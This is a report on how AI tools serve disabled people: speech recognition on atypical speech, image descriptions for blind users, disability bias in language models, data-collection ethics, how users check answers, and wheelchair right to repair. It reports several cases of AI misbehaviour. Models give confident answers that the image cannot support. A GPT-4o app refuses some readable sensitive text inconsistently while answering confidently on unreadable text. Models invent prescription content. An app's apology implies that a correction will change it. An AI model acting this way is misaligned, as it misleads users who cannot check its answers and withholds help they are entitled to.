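Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words before it, so they tend to leave out repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps them. Someone dictating an article would want Canary, while a speech therapist would want the CTC model. Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that evaluated both kinds of transcript, with and without repetitions. The weakest model had error rates above 65% on both, so for some systems the choice between them hardly matters.

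### Training

Speech recognition systems make fewer errors on disabled people's speech when they are trained on it. In the 2025 competition that Zheng and colleagues describe, 22 teams built systems using the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings, and the organisers ranked them on speakers who were not in the training data. The best existing model the organisers had tried without further training, an older version of Whisper, got 17.8% of words wrong. Twelve teams beat it, and the winner got 8.1% wrong. The winning team fine-tuned a general NVIDIA model (continued its training on a smaller, specialised dataset). These error rates are slightly low because the organisers scored each recording against two transcripts, one with hesitations and one without, and used the lower error.

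In the same tests, Whisper large-v3 made more errors on these speakers than the older large-v2 did (22.8% against 17.8%). An automatic update can therefore make an app worse for disabled users even if it improves the app for users in general, and a developer who does not test on disabled users will not notice.

In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Whisper on artificial stuttered speech. The version trained only on stuttered speech made the fewest errors on both stuttered and fluent recordings, outperforming a version trained on both kinds of speech. The researchers could not fully explain this, and it is one study in one language, but it gives no support to the idea that improving speech recognition for disabled people must make it worse for everyone else.

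### How an average hides a group

Suppose a captioning app has an error rate of 40% on the speech of 1% of its users and 5% on everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.35%, which makes the app look good. Even if it failed completely for that 1%, the overall rate would be only 5.95%.

The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Cutting the small group's error rate from 40% to 5% would lower the overall rate by 0.35 points. Lowering everyone else's rate from 5% to about 4.65% would have the same effect and is probably easier.

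Real results for dysarthric speech vary even more than in this example. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. For mild dysarthria, the best services got around 1% to 2% of words wrong, which is as good as on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong. Whisper's error rates were 1.6% for mild, 17.7% for moderate and 52.9% for severe cases. Its average over all the recordings works out at about 27%, which is well above its rate for moderate cases and about half its rate for severe ones.

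Newer general-purpose models did no better than dedicated speech services on severe dysarthria. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error rate of 60%. This fell to 53% when the researchers told it to transcribe the English word for word, mainly because it then switched into other languages less often. The study left out recordings of one or two words, so it did not test short commands such as "stop".

It is difficult to fix this by reporting a separate score for each group when the groups are small and varied. The severe group in this study had only four people. One had an average error rate of 49% across the eight services, and another had 78%. A fifth person could have changed the group's result considerably.

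The usual 95% margin of error for the average error rate of *n* people is about 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of their error rates. Among the test speakers with Parkinson's disease in the 2025 competition, the baseline model's error rates had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With four people, the margin is roughly plus or minus 19 points, and a proper correction for so few people would widen it. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 58 people. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need roughly 5,800 people to include that many, so a developer has to recruit them deliberately.

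Collecting more recordings from the same four people would help very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Dividing the group by cause or severity leaves even fewer people in each part. Zheng and colleagues gave separate results only for Parkinson's disease and ALS, since too few test speakers had the other three conditions. Withholding unreliable figures is sound statistical practice, but it means a person with Down syndrome can't tell whether the winning system would recognize her speech. Publishing each speaker's result, as Alsayegh and Masood did, at least lets readers see how much results vary between speakers.

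### Blind people's photos of products

Garg and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of AI image-description tools on the data their users produce. They began with a March 2025 online survey of 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who already used AI to describe images. About 77% used it at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries. Around two thirds relied mostly or only on AI to read food labels, and more than 45% did so for medicine labels, despite some tools' warnings against it.

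Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking the photo was the hardest part. Most people needed two or three photos, and nearly half said getting the information usually took two to four minutes. One respondent wrote that many users had been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us." People said the most frequent error was an accurate description that left out something essential. The AI might identify beans but not the kind, or read everything on a lipstick except the colour. Outright mistakes could be dangerous. One tool identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband was very allergic.

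More than 80% of the respondents had a bachelor's degree, and all were regular AI users recruited through email lists, including those of two national blindness organisations. The survey therefore left out people who had tried these tools and given up, so it may understate the difficulties.

For the test, the researchers used VizWiz, a public collection of photos taken by blind people. They kept photos that showed a single product and that most human annotators could describe. Of these 1,859 photos, 729 were clean and 1,130 had a flaw, usually blur, bad framing or a rotated product. Four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and labelling the flawed photos. They recorded the product, brand and variety because the survey had shown that people needed all three.

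Two commercial vision-language models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open ones (Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B) then described every photo. These models take in images and produce text. Because automatic scoring can give high scores to plausible but wrong descriptions, the researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand without knowing which model had written them. They counted a description as wrong if it missed the variety or mistook fried chicken for grilled. The table shows the share of correct descriptions.

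| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

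In a statistical analysis that accounted for the type of label, blur was the most damaging flaw, followed by framing and then rotation. But Molmo had the most trouble with rotated products, and Gemini with badly framed ones. Large panels of text, such as nutrition labels, also made errors more likely, while the curved labels on cans made no significant difference by themselves.

The models sometimes gave confident, specific wrong answers. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. When a photo of a pack of Sprite Zero cut off part of the brand name, three models answered Pepsi and GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper.

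The study also shows how an average can mislead. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on the study's 1,859 photos, of which 39% were clean, but would score about 97% on a benchmark where 95% were clean. A blind shopper's score depends on her own photos, and may be lower than 84% because the researchers removed photos that people could not recognise. On the other hand, they marked answers strictly, and a partly correct description can still be useful. The results cover mainly American products and models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the exact percentages are out of date, though the photos would make a good test for the new ones.

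The researchers, who are all sighted, conclude that developers should train models to cope with flawed photos before asking blind people to take better ones. This seems right, since people could identify the products in these photos. Some respondents also had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady, which photography advice would not fix.

### Bias in language models

General-purpose language models also generate the text in many assistive products. For example, Seeing AI and Be My AI both use a GPT-4 class model, according to Garg and colleagues. Any bias about disability in these models can therefore reach disabled people through the tools they depend on.

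*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, asked 29 models to choose between pairs of invented CVs for 177 occupations, with 70,800 pairs per model. The CVs stated gender, race and whether the person reported a disability. Models trained in how to respond to people chose disabled candidates 6% less often, after allowing for qualifications. This means they would choose a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical one about 48 times in 100. Women had an advantage of 13%, and Black candidates 8%.

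Alignment, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences, seems to be part of the cause. The researchers compared ten aligned models with their unaligned versions and found that alignment made the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. In the safety portion of the training data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, against 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability came 34% below gender and 40% below race. These gaps are a plausible explanation for the larger penalty, but confirming it would require retraining a model with more balanced data.

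Human employers are much worse. In earlier field experiments, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than equally qualified non-disabled applicants, though the comparison is loose because those experiments counted replies to job applications, whereas the models had to choose one of two CVs. Some models favoured disabled candidates. But bias can vary from one employer to another. If thousands of companies use the same model, a small penalty would affect the same people each time.

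*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) examines conversations with AI models. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, developed its categories of harm with disabled people, more than 100 of whom took part in workshops. They put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4, and people with lived experience of disability judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The judges rated 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful, ranging from 16% for Phi-4 to 32% for Llama. One answer included an instruction for a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. Prompts about visual impairment led to harmful answers 37% of the time, about twice the rate for neurodiversity and learning disabilities.

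The overall rate of harmful answers, 23.6%, is not the rate in ordinary use, because more than half of the prompts were deliberate provocations. Among the harmless prompts, about one in seven still produced an answer that both judges considered harmful. The judges disagreed about 143 answers, especially over pity and over whether an answer had wrongly ignored disability, and a fifth person without lived experience of disability settled these cases. The overall rate would have been about 13% if that person had ruled every disputed answer safe and 40% if they had ruled every one harmful, so it is uncertain here too which answers were harmful, even with disabled people as the judges.

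Standard safety filters miss almost all of the harmful content about disability. Kim and colleagues tested two, which caught 1% and 2% of the harmful answers. In *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of hiring conversations written by language models, every model produced ableist content and widely used safety tools flagged none of it. These filters mainly detect abuse, but most of the harm consists of stereotypes, pity and bad advice. *AccessEval* compared 21 models' answers to matched questions with and without a mention of disability. When the question mentioned disability, the answers had more factual errors, a more negative tone and more stereotypes.

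None of these figures describes the leading models of late 2026, because the commercial models in the hiring study were versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and both have successors. Developers can change alignment data fairly quickly, and a company that read these studies could have fixed some of the problems. But the pattern appeared in models from many companies, and a developer who relied on standard filters would not have noticed it. New models should probably have to pass a test for disability bias before anyone assumes the bias is gone.

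### Objections to collecting more data

Better datasets require disabled people to hand over recordings, photos and medical details. Removing a name does little to hide the identity of a speaker with an unusual voice, and the rarer the condition, the easier the person is to identify. Photos taken at home can also include things the photographer did not know were in the frame. Among the blind people Garg and colleagues surveyed, 46.5% would mostly turn to a human helper when data privacy mattered most. One respondent called the choice a "catch-22" because a human could also copy down the information.

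Supporters of inclusive datasets reply that careful handling can reduce the risk. The organisers of the speech competition kept the test recordings on a private server and ran the teams' models there. This protected only the test speakers, because around 40 groups signed an agreement to use the data and could download the training recordings of 369 people. Artificial data would avoid some of the exposure. Garg and colleagues suggest blurring or cropping clean photos for training, while still testing on real ones. Tang and colleagues doubt that synthetic speech can replace real stuttering, much of which a listener cannot hear.

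Collecting data also takes work, and some products leave it to disabled users, who record samples of their own voices to improve a product that already works for other people. A few hundred paid volunteers could instead record samples for a shared dataset and spare everyone else the work.

Better recognition may serve norms that disabled people reject. Recordings of stuttering could improve captions, but they could also train software that marks speakers down for disfluency. Developers could use data on autistic people's faces to build a system that drills them in eye contact. Tang and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is not enough to make AI inclusive.

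People who build these datasets can answer that leaving disabled people out also does harm. Voice control is the only practical way for some people with motor impairments to use a computer, and a system that gets half their words wrong is useless to them whatever its designers think about disability. Accurate recognition doesn't have to erase a stutter either. The Speech Accessibility Project supplies transcripts with and without hesitations, so a developer can let the speaker choose. Tang and colleagues also collect stuttered speech, and people who stutter help write the labelling rules. Their disagreement with other dataset builders is therefore mostly about who controls the data and what it is for, which is also why some disabled communities run their own datasets.

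Collecting more data from disabled people works well for captions, dictation and product labels, where they want the technology and complain that it fails. It does not solve the problem when they oppose a system's purpose. For example, more data would make software better at training autistic people to imitate others, so the better decision may be not to collect it.

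## Why users often cannot check what an AI tool tells them

Better training data makes mistakes rarer, but every AI tool will still make some, so it matters whether the user notices them. A blind person who asks an app to read a menu cannot check the answer by looking at the menu, as a sighted person could, because she is using the app in place of sight. Similarly, a deaf person reading captions may have no way of telling that a word is missing.

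A wrong description usually sounds just like a right one. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), two AI models described charts confidently and by default gave no sign of uncertainty. When asked to write for a blind reader, both left out significant information, explaining that short descriptions were "best practice". Blind readers therefore got less complete descriptions, though they were the least able to notice what was missing.

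### From a medicine label to a decision

A blind woman who wants to know how many tablets to take might photograph the bottle, have an app turn the picture into a spoken answer, and act on what she hears. An error can go unnoticed at each step.

A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle for an AI tool to read cannot directly check whether the dosage line is blurred or out of frame. The label curves round the bottle, so a single picture shows only part of it. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people who used visual description tools at least weekly. One found prescription bottles hard to scan because the user has to keep turning them. In document mode, Microsoft's Seeing AI announces which edges of a page the camera can see, but the user must work out which way to move the phone and how far.

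*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) examines a prescription-reading app that runs entirely on a phone. A photo of the prescription goes through a text-recognition program, a quality check, a small language model and a set of rules, and a medicine can drop out at any of these stages. The user then hears a shorter list, with nothing to show that an item is missing.

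Older text-recognition programs made mistakes that people could hear. They often read the letter *m* as *rn*, and one person told Alharbi and colleagues that web addresses regularly ended in "dot corn". Users corrected such errors without thinking. A large AI model usually answers in fluent sentences, which makes its mistakes harder to hear. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied how 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app's errors included wrong medicine doses, such as 100 mg for 200 mg, which a listener has no reason to doubt because both are ordinary doses.

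The only check left to the woman is to compare the answer with what she already knows. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this worked. Someone asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medicine, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the tube contained no tablets, but the same wrong instruction would have sounded reasonable for a bottle of tablets. That person no longer uses AI for such tasks and always confirms with a human.

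### Ratings and errors

The case of the tube comes from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit. Between July and mid-October 2025, 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally answered the survey online, by phone or in American Sign Language, and 1,070 of them had a disability or health condition. More than 15 disability organisations helped to develop the questions. About 72% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and the survey left out people who did not use AI, so the results describe fairly educated users who have found some use for AI.

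In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the answers about assistive uses. The table compares the two groups that depend most on AI descriptions and captions.

| | Blind and low-vision people, AI descriptions | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, AI captions |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the analysis | 290 | 54 |
| Share of the group who used the tool | 79% | 61% |
| Used it at least daily | 51% | 54% |
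| Reported a mistake that hurt them | 21% | 24% |
| Non-disabled users reporting such a mistake | 9% | 4% |

Among blind and low-vision users, 93% wanted text read, and 76% also used the tools for details such as what was in a can. One person used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and a person who checked the forms caught errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. Captions gave another user the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. A third wrote that one skipped word had almost killed their dog.

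Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users suffer more from errors because they cannot check the picture and because they use the tools for riskier tasks. How often people use the tools probably matters too. Only 9% of sighted people who used AI descriptions did so daily, so they had far fewer chances to encounter a bad mistake. The survey therefore does not show that any single description is more dangerous to a blind user. It also misses errors that nobody noticed.

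Communication aids were much rarer, with only 27 users in the survey. Of these, 30% rated their device's voice very good, 26% rated it bad or very bad, and 22% said it did not represent them at all. Most people who use these aids can hear the device speak, so checking its words is less of a problem than having a voice that suits them.

Most users of AI descriptions rated them "mostly accurate" (57%), while 29% chose "somewhat accurate" and 8% "extremely accurate". Disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to choose "mostly accurate" for descriptions (59% against 52%), but less likely to choose it for captions (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people can detect caption errors more easily than description errors. That fits the sample, because about 90% of the disabled caption users could hear and so could compare the text with the speech. But some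 blind users may also rate descriptions generously because they remember worse tools.

Over two weeks in late 2024, the 20 participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues made 551 entries, each with a photo, the app's description and any follow-up questions. On average they rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. The researchers compared the app's output with the photos and found no false information in 91.8% of the first descriptions. The follow-up answers were much less accurate. Of 549 questions answerable from the photos, the app answered 57% correctly, gave some false information on 22% and declined to answer 11%. The rest got incomplete answers or none.

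The app did worst on questions about text. It answered 118 of the 156, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained false information.

People can be satisfied with such a tool because they only mark it down for mistakes they notice. If 22% of answers contain an error and a user notices a quarter of those errors, she will see errors in about 5.5% of answers. In the diaries, low ratings often came from people who had learned that an answer was wrong. The app told one man that his cheese had no blue mould, and he gave the answer a low trust score after a friend saw the mould.

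Privacy limits what people will use the tools for. About 60% of users of AI descriptions told AFB they would rather have AI than a human read sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the picture. If the picture went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled users still preferred AI. An app that runs on the phone solves this problem but has to use a much smaller model, and unrelated text on the page easily causes small models to make mistakes. A blind person with a prescription may therefore have to choose between the more private tool and the more accurate one.

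### How users check, and what it costs

Blind users have found many ways to catch errors. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed in autumn 2023 often first tried an app on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands the bar did not sell. The user concluded that the app had recognised one tequila and then made up the next. These tests show people where a tool is weak, but the results can go out of date when the company changes the model.

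Users can quickly check some answers by touch or sound. One person whose app suggested that a package was ice pops or an ice cream bar could feel three corn cobs through the wrapping. Another told cans of beans from cans of tomatoes by shaking them. These methods work best for familiar objects, and shaking cannot reveal the strength of a pill.

Retaking a photo may help if the first was poor, but users often cannot tell whether it was. One interviewee wondered whether the mistakes came from the app or from their own "picture taking skills". Users who blame themselves will keep retaking photos of something the model cannot recognise.

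Many people check an app's answer with a second app. This can expose a mistake without showing what the right answer is. When one person photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another reported a hat. Matching answers can also be wrong, because several apps rely on similar models and all of them receive the same blurred photo of a label.

Checking one app against a second helps, but far less than the user might think if both apps tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each app misreads one label in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, and two wrong answers match half the time, both apps are right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 2% of the time, so about 3% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that half of each app's mistakes come from smudges that make both apps give the same wrong answer, and that they never make their other mistakes on the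 same label. Both apps are then right 70% of the time and give the same wrong answer 10% of the time, so 12.5% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

Users can sometimes test an AI tool's answer better with an ordinary device. After Be My AI read out the extension number of a work phone, the user rang that number and reached the school counsellor. The call proved the answer wrong, which a second photo could not have done.

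Blind people turn to sighted people for help when a mistake would be serious. This help can also make later AI checks safer. One man's father showed him where to point the camera at his utility bill so that it captured the amount due and left out his account number. But friends are not always available, volunteers may take time to answer, and professional services such as Aira charge money. Getting help also means showing someone else private things, such as a bank letter or medicine.

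A human helper can contribute more than eyesight. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman in Denmark as she looked for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with an experienced sighted volunteer over the phone. The volunteer could start a new action in response to what came into view, while the voice agent had to be prompted by the woman, who could not see when a question was worth asking. The researchers analysed only two recordings of one person, who had already searched the blanket once before she worked with the volunteer, so the comparison does not show how often an agent fails. But this difference matters for any task in which the user is looking for something she cannot see.

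### Explanations that need sight

AI researchers have developed ways to help people judge a model's answer, many of them visual. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, so a person can see whether the model used the right line of a document. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), people who used such visual explanations reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones and could often work out the correct answer from the explanation alone.

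A blind person needs a heatmap described, like any other picture, so *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) warns that such visual explanations make checking even harder. Charts have the same problem when they show uncertainty as a shaded band around a line. *From Plots to Words* (2026) proposes describing a forecast's uncertainty in text, but the researchers did not design or test their system with blind people or claim that it was accessible.

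Touch can sometimes replace a heatmap as a way to check an AI tool's answer. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a map for a laptop trackpad, developed with a blind co-designer. A hum grows louder as the user's finger nears a building, and the trackpad vibrates when the finger crosses the building's edge. The user can ask an AI agent where the theatre is, then move her finger that way and feel whether it is there. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the system and used the trackpad to check spoken directions. The method depends on reliable map data, which a photo of an unfamiliar kitchen does not provide.

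Another idea is to give each answer a confidence score. The commercial apps did not offer one when Alharbi and colleagues did their interviews, and interviewees disagreed about whether they should. One would have used a low score as a cue to find a human reader, another wanted to know which part of the document was uncertain, and a third was too busy to listen to extra information about an answer that either worked or did not.

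One interviewee raised the more basic objection that the app has nothing to check its answer against, so it cannot measure its own accuracy. A confidence score can still be useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Developers can test this on photos with known contents, but they should use photos taken by blind people, because a score that is reliable on clear pictures may be far too high on blurred ones.

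Even with a calibrated score, a user can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose an app reads a 40-word label and has a 99% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others. Its chance of reading the whole label correctly is 0.99^40, or about 67%. An app that is 99% accurate per word therefore has about a one in three chance of getting at least one word wrong, and that word could be the dose. A warning on the doubtful word would be much more useful than an overall figure.

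Researchers do not always test ways of judging AI output with the people meant to use them. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) introduces quality scores for AI explanations, partly to help blind users decide when to trust a model. The researchers tested the scores with paid workers from an online recruitment site and left extensive testing with blind people for later.

An app could also say when a photo does not contain the answer. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports that researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh surveyed 106 people and built tests from the everyday problems that blind and visually impaired respondents described. The tests, which they gave to 13 freely available models, included questions that the picture or video could not answer. The models often guessed without signalling any doubt. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers,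 said that the hardest questions got the most confident answers. The study did not include leading commercial models, which may behave better.

The GPT-4o app in the diary study had a worse fault. It often refused to read text that it classed as sensitive, yet answered confidently when text was unreadable. It was also inconsistent about sensitive text, reading out one man's salary letter in full but refusing to read the details on another's mail. Users cannot tell from a privacy refusal whether the app could have read the page.

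Barcode scanning is less flexible, but users can more easily tell when it has failed. A man who shopped at a small Mexican grocery told Alharbi and colleagues that he could spend six minutes finding a barcode, only to hear that Seeing AI did not recognise the product, which infuriated him.

### Comparing several models

An app could run several models and tell the user where their answers differ. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions. The researchers chose nine images likely to produce varied answers, including a map, a medicine bottle and a dragonfly photo. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times on each image, which gave nine descriptions per image.

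Each participant worked through all nine images, three with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with a combined version. The combined version merged the descriptions into one text that kept the variations, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood", and added a short summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, then rated the reliability of what they had read from 1 to 7.

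| Version | Claims flagged per image | Errors and guesses caught, in total | Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | Average reliability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

With the combined version, people caught about five times as many errors and guesses as with a single description, and they trusted it less. Most of their other flags concerned matters of opinion. The list worked nearly as well, but most participants found it too much to take in, because a screen reader reads text in order and the listener has to remember one description while hearing the next. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best.

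The single descriptions also showed that tone can be a poor guide to accuracy. One participant trusted a chart description because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Another criticised a description for saying "appears to be". Companies may lose users if their models express doubt and competitors' models do not, which gives them a reason to keep their products sounding certain.

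The experiment has two main limits. The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and the images were hard, so lower trust was the right response. It is unclear whether the combined version would also make people doubt good descriptions of easy images. Some participants doubted a detail because only one or two models mentioned it, even when it was correct.

Comparing models also fails when several models make the same mistake. Three out of four models called the Sprite Zero in Garg and colleagues' photo Pepsi, so a summary of their answers would strongly support the wrong drink. When models disagree about the dose of a medicine, the user should probably call the pharmacist, and agreement between models should not be the only check.

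### Complaints that never reach the maker

Users can report errors to companies only if they notice them. The interfaces add more obstacles. In the AFB survey, 10% of disabled people had met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of non-disabled people. Common examples were inaccessible videos and training that required a mouse. One blind or low-vision person attended a school session in which the trainer did everything on a screen at the front of the room.

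Reporting an error can take more effort than the original task. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed described having to find the feedback option and then fetch a Bluetooth keyboard, because typing on the phone was slow and dictation would make more mistakes. This person was willing to help but wanted the company to pay for the work. Another asked how blind people who use communication aids were supposed to fill in a form. A constant user of Seeing AI said that being asked for feedback after every scan "would drive me crazy".

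Correcting Be My AI in conversation may feel like reporting a fault without having the same effect. The person who had received the wrong phone extension told Be My AI about the mistake, got an apology and believed that such corrections let users improve the app. But the apology does not show that anyone at the company will see the error or that the model will change. When another user asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, Be My AI still called it a hiking pole.

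A company that relies on complaints will therefore hear least about plausible errors, which are the most dangerous. It could find more of them by paying blind users to contribute photos and having sighted staff compare the app's answers with the pictures, much as the researchers did in the diary study. It could also let users save each photo with the app's answer. One interviewee wanted to save Be My AI's answers for later comparison, and a saved record would be useful evidence if a wrong description led to a legal claim.

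### An imperfect description or none

Many blind people know all this and still want the tools. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed called them "more of a guidance thing than a full support thing". In the diary study, a man on a plane asked about the buttons above his seat. The answer was inaccurate but helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he thought this kind of access could be "really life-changing". He also did not have to ask a sighted passenger, who could have told him more.

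This is a good argument where mistakes do little harm, as with a wrong description of a holiday photo. Warnings on every sentence would make the tool tiresome there. The argument also explains why refusing to describe things can be a poor form of caution, as with the safety filter that would have blocked images only for blind users. It is weaker for doses and allergens, where a confident error can be worse than no answer because it stops the user from asking someone else.

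The tools have also improved. In an earlier diary study of an older kind of captioning model, by some of the same researchers, only 32% of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have written, and average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5. The rise to 91.8% and 4.13 overstates the gain somewhat, because the newer study counted false statements instead of comparing descriptions with a human's, and its app limited the first description to one sentence, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the change in satisfaction is large, and GPT-4o is itself now an old model.

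Newer models still make mistakes with medicines. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, with three runs per model. All four read the table of medicines 20 to 29 percentage points less accurately than the rest of the page, and all invented some content. The most dangerous inventions came mostly from gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs, so a sharper photo would not have prevented most of them.

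The models also left more blanks where the handwriting was difficult but legible, so a blank did not reliably mean that the page was unreadable. Handwritten prescriptions are harder to read than a pharmacy's printed label, and models released since September may do better. But the test did not use photos taken by blind people, which would have added blur and missing edges. For now, a blind person who needs to know a dose has good reason to use the app to find the right bottle and to confirm with a pharmacist how many tablets to take.

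## Locks on repair and modification

Owners who know what is wrong with a device may still be unable to repair it. Oliver Giminaro of Colorado, who has used a wheelchair for 31 years, described his experience in *‘Right to Repair’ Bill Aims to Empower Colorado Power Wheelchair Users*, published in the magazine New Mobility. When a bracket on his chair broke, his background in mechanical engineering helped him recognize the problem. The supplier took weeks to send a technician, who agreed that the bracket was broken, and a few more weeks to replace it. Giminaro was certain he could have replaced it himself with the right part.

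### From a broken part to a working chair

An owner who wants to repair or adjust a powered wheelchair faces several obstacles and usually has to overcome all of them to succeed.

The most basic obstacle to repair is getting the part. The two largest American wheelchair suppliers generally refuse to sell parts to users or outside technicians, according to Mother Jones' *Wheelchair Users Are Finally Winning the Right to Repair*. Manuals, wiring diagrams and lists of fault codes may go only to authorised dealers. The chair's computer may need a dealer's program before it will work with a new joystick, or a password before anyone can change how fast the chair accelerates. Julie Reiskin, who runs the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, told New Mobility that even people who repair chairs for a living "spend hours and hours on hold" to get the codes.

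An insurer that paid for the chair may also insist on approving each repair. Until July 2024, Iowans on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, needed an in-person prescription from a doctor before anyone could repair their powered wheelchairs. Josh Turek, a state representative who uses a wheelchair and once worked for one of the large suppliers, proposed a bill to end the rule. It passed the Iowa House unanimously and stalled in the Senate, but the state's health department made the change anyway. An owner who can afford to pay for the repair herself can avoid insurance approval.

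Some owners also worry that an outside repair will void their warranty. Under US federal law, a manufacturer generally cannot make a warranty conditional on using its own repairers, though it can refuse to cover damage that an outside repair caused. Copyright law can also make it illegal to get past a software lock, even on a device the person owns.

### The Alber e-motion M25

The German company Alber makes the e-motion M25, a pair of motorised wheels that replace the rear wheels of a manual wheelchair. Sensors in the rims measure each push, and motors in the hubs add force, which spares the user's shoulders and helps on slopes. The drive costs about €6,000, according to *Pwn2Roll* (2025), the programme entry for a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual hacker conference.

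Owners then pay for extra functions in a phone app, at prices listed in Alber's *Produkthandbuch 2026* (2026), a catalogue for dealers. The motors normally stop helping at 6 km/h. Raising this limit to 8.5 km/h costs €99.99 and cuts the time for a kilometre from ten minutes to about seven. Cruise control, which holds a speed without further pushing, costs another €99.99. A function that lets the phone replace Alber's remote control, which switches between two levels of motor assistance and turns on some safety functions, also costs €99.99. Steering the empty chair by phone costs €39.99 and a push counter €9.99. The full set costs €299.99 after a free 30-day trial.

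The remote control costs up to €595, according to *39C3*, the German technology site heise online's report on the talk. People with little hand function may be the ones who pay that price. A phone's touchscreen can be hard to use with weak or stiff fingers, and Alber advertises that the remote's buttons need little force.

The prices led Elfy, a security researcher who uses these wheels, to study how the paid functions worked. In her talk on 27 December 2025, she praised the hardware but said she had found that paying changed nothing in the wheels, which could already do everything the app sold. "Only certain parts of the application become visible" after payment, she said. She wrote a program of a few hundred lines that replaced the remote and several of the paid functions, together worth nearly €2,000 by her count. She also said that a version of the drive costing about €8,000 used the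 same wheels with different software and another remote. These are one researcher's findings, but Alber's catalogue describes the paid package as unlocking functions in the app, which is consistent with her main finding.

Alber has a case for charging separately, since software costs money to write and test even if copying it is free, and buyers who never want to go faster than 6 km/h don't have to pay for the extra speed. But the full package would add only about 5% to a €6,000 price, so including it would not have made the drive much more expensive. The M25 is in the register of aids that German health insurers use, while the extra functions are sold in an app store, so an owner whose insurer paid for the wheels will probably have to pay for the speed herself.

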